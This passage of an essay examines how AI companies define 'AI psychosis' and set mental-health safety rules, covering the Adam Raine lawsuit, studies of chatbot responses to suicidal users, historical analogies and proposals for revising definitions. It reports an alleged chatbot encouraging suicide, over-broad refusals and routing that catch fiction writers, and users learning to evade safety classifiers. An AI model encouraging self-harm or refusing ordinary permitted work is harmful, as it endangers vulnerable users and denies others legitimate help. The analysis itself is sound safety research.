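Separate, narrower rules would serve these people better than a definition of "AI psychosis" wide enough to cover them all, because they need different responses. The man with the stove needs the chatbot to stop answering the same question, the manic user needs sleep, and the woman with anorexia needs a chatbot that won't set her a calorie target.

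### Detecting danger and failing to act

A user can be harmed even when the definition is right. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Nielsen and Osler recount the parents' allegation that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" over thousands of pages of conversation. The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted a person. According to their complaint, the last photograph he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI has denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

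If the family's account is correct, OpenAI made two different mistakes. Its system failed to recognise the photograph, which a better classifier might have recognised. OpenAI also failed to act on the 377 flags, and a broader definition would not have helped with this because the existing one already covered him. OpenAI's reply raises another possibility, that the chatbot responded repeatedly but its responses did not work.

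Recent research suggests that chatbots now detect explicit suicidal statements very well but differ greatly in what they do next. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined suggestions of outside help up to ten times. Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five pairs of successive versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

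Persistence isn't necessarily better. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply to a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 2%. Claude also returned to the referral in 76% of conversations after the user had changed the subject. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked why the user didn't want it, although the reason might be something the chatbot could work around, such as a fear of the police. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions that consumer apps add, so the apps may behave differently.

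Better detection may not improve a model's reply. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight mostly small models thousands of social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Telling the models what kind of post they were reading made them more willing to engage, but did not reliably make their replies safer and sometimes made them worse. Instructions written with clinicians, which explained how to acknowledge the message and check on immediate safety, consistently reduced both refusals and risky replies. A language model graded the replies, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

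After a serious incident, a company should first check whether it had already flagged the user. If it had, rewriting the definition probably won't help.

### Excited delirium

Bad definitions can last a long time once institutions depend on them. In 1985 Charles Wetli, a medical examiner in Miami, and the psychiatrist David Fishbain described sudden deaths among agitated cocaine users. "Excited delirium" became the name for a supposed condition of extreme agitation, great strength and sudden collapse. It never entered the DSM or the ICD, but the American College of Emergency Physicians endorsed it in 2009 and police forces taught officers to look for it.

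The 2009 paper's list of typical features included not complying with police, which fits almost anyone who is frightened, psychotic or resisting arrest. Medical examiners gave excited delirium as the cause of death for people who died while officers restrained them, and a disproportionate share of those who died were Black. In 2019, after police in Colorado restrained Elijah McClain, paramedics decided that he had the condition and injected him with ketamine. He died days later, and a pathologist eventually attributed his death to the drug. Ellen Strömmer and colleagues pooled published cases in 2020 and found no evidence that excited delirium was fatal without aggressive restraint.

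The American Medical Association rejected the diagnosis in 2021, and the National Association of Medical Examiners did so in 2023. The emergency physicians withdrew their 2009 paper in 2023 as well.

The criteria for excited delirium were vague, and the people who applied them often had an interest in the answer. An AI company could have a similar interest after a death, since calling the user psychotic draws attention away from the product. But the comparison is weak in other ways. The term "AI psychosis" mentions the product, so it tends to direct blame towards the company. Showing someone a helpline banner is also far less dangerous than injecting them with ketamine. And AI companies usually have a full transcript that outside experts could examine, whereas deaths in custody often left only the officers' accounts.

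### Gaming disorder

In 2017 Espen Aarseth and more than two dozen other researchers urged the World Health Organization to drop gaming disorder from the draft ICD-11. They argued that the research was poor, that the criteria borrowed too heavily from drug and gambling addiction, and that the diagnosis would stigmatise millions of healthy players. Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues replied in 2018 that people were already seeking treatment and that health services needed a diagnosis to provide it. The WHO kept the diagnosis in the final version.

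The final definition includes safeguards against some of the over-inclusion that critics feared. A person must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and continued despite harm. The pattern must also cause significant impairment and normally last at least 12 months. Prevalence is still difficult to measure. When Matthew Stevens and colleagues pooled prevalence studies in 2021, they estimated about 3% overall, but only about 2% from the studies with stricter sampling.

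AI companies could usefully copy gaming disorder's requirement of impairment, which would exclude many people who are merely fond of a chatbot. They can't copy its 12-month requirement, because a user who has been awake for three nights needs help now. Critics of gaming disorder complained about the quality of dozens of surveys, but researchers have hardly any surveys on AI psychosis. A chatbot may also tell users that their delusions are true, which a game does not usually do.

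### Looping effects and concept creep

Even a good definition can stop fitting the people it describes. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in the 1990s that people, unlike rocks, change their behaviour in response to how others classify them, and the classification then has to change too. He called this a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality, an extremely rare diagnosis until the 1970s. By the early 1990s, thousands of patients had received it and the typical number of personalities per patient had grown, as patients and therapists learned what the condition was supposed to look like.

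Au Yeung and colleagues expect some people to interpret their experiences through the label "AI psychosis", which they may have learned online or from a chatbot. Users can also adapt to the software. One woman told Tang and colleagues that she preferred blunt refusals because they showed her that something she had written was "tripping the system". Users who learn which words trigger refusals can avoid them. A classifier trained on last year's conversations would then flag fewer people, even though no one's condition had improved.

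In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described a related problem, concept creep. He argued that concepts such as trauma, bullying and addiction had expanded downwards to milder cases and outwards to new kinds of case. OpenAI's routing trigger expanded downwards within a month, from "acute distress" to "emotional topics". Au Yeung and colleagues warn of an outward expansion, as people begin to use "AI psychosis" for mania without psychosis, emotional dependence and even a chatbot's own errors.

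Haslam did not think concept creep was always bad, since a broader concept of abuse can draw attention to real harm that people used to ignore. A safety rule with a broader definition needs a response that still suits the added cases. For example, a helpline number is appropriate for someone who has only a passive wish to die, but a game of Dungeons & Dragons doesn't call for a stricter model.

### How to revise a definition

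OpenAI's warning that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones is honest, but a company can largely avoid the problem. It should give each definition a version number and a date, and record the version with every label, flag and published figure. When it changes a definition, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while. Suppose it does this with 100,000 conversations:

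| | New version flags | New version does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 120 | 30 |
| Old version does not flag | 80 | 99,770 |

The old version of the definition flags 150 conversations and the new one flags 200, so the count rises by a third although the users are the same. If the new version flags 220 of the next 100,000 conversations, the increase since the change is 10%, whereas comparing 220 with the old version's 150 would give 47%. Reviewers can also save work by reading only the 110 conversations on which the versions disagree. If most of the 80 conversations flagged only by the new version are fiction, the company should keep the old definition.

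Appeals help find definitions that are too broad, provided users know they have been flagged. A novelist should be able to get her usual model back by explaining what she is writing. But a manic user may sincerely insist that he has never felt better, so an appeal shouldn't stop the chatbot from asking about his sleep. The company should also count appeals by subject, since many complaints about prayer would suggest that the definition wrongly covers religious users.

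Appeals can't reveal the users a definition misses, so reviewers also have to read unflagged conversations. A random sample contains few rare cases, so the company should also search where misses are likely, such as among users who write all night or ask the same question dozens of times. This search can reveal a type of case that nobody had thought of, but it can't show how common that type is.

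Outside experts, including people who have had these episodes, should help write each major revision. Au Yeung and colleagues note that most published cases come from wealthy, English-speaking countries, so some of the experts should come from elsewhere. Patients may well judge a rule differently from clinicians. In the survey by Tang and colleagues, professionals rated examples of chatbot refusals 4.07 on average on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, and users rated them 3.64. The gap is small for a sample of 53, so it is only a reason to ask both groups. Where the experts still disagree, the company should publish the disagreement along with the definition.

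No single group has all the information needed to correct a definition. As Au Yeung and colleagues point out, clinicians see patients but not the workings of the model, developers see the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have power but little information. Incident reports would help these groups share what they know. Users, families and doctors need a simple way to report harm to a company, and the company should check each report against the conversations it flagged. A case registry would go further by following patients for years and, with their consent, keeping their chat transcripts alongside their diagnoses. It could show whether the people a definition covers have anything in common besides using a chatbot. The data would be extremely sensitive, so a hospital or university would be a better host than an AI company.

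Finally, each definition should expire unless somebody renews it. Without a deadline, a provisional category can last indefinitely. Attenuated psychosis syndrome, for example, is still listed as a condition for further study. A year seems reasonable for a definition that triggers a banner, and six months for one that can lead to a call to relatives or the police. A useful protection could lapse because a committee was late, so when a definition expires, the company should stop the intrusive responses but keep the mild ones until the review is finished.

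### Acting before a category is valid

This procedure would take time and money, and critics could object that people are being harmed now. As Au Yeung and colleagues put it, "the nosological debate must not become a reason for delay." They are right that waiting for validity is not a serious option. Doctors rightly treat schizophrenia although it has not met Kendell and Jablensky's standard for validity, and "AI psychosis" might never meet it.

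Urgency alone does not justify every response. The doctors who endorsed excited delirium believed they were helping people in immediate danger, but the label helped justify dangerous treatment. A provisional category is enough reason to ask about sleep or show a helpline banner. A call to the police should depend on specific evidence of danger rather than the label.

The objection also depends on early action protecting people, which often nobody has tested. Nepal and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how a chatbot should respond when a suicidal user refuses help. A company that acts on a provisional definition should therefore test whether its response works as it introduces it. OpenAI could have given its safety router to a random half of users at first, then compared how often people in each half accepted help, abandoned the conversation or mentioned their distress again.
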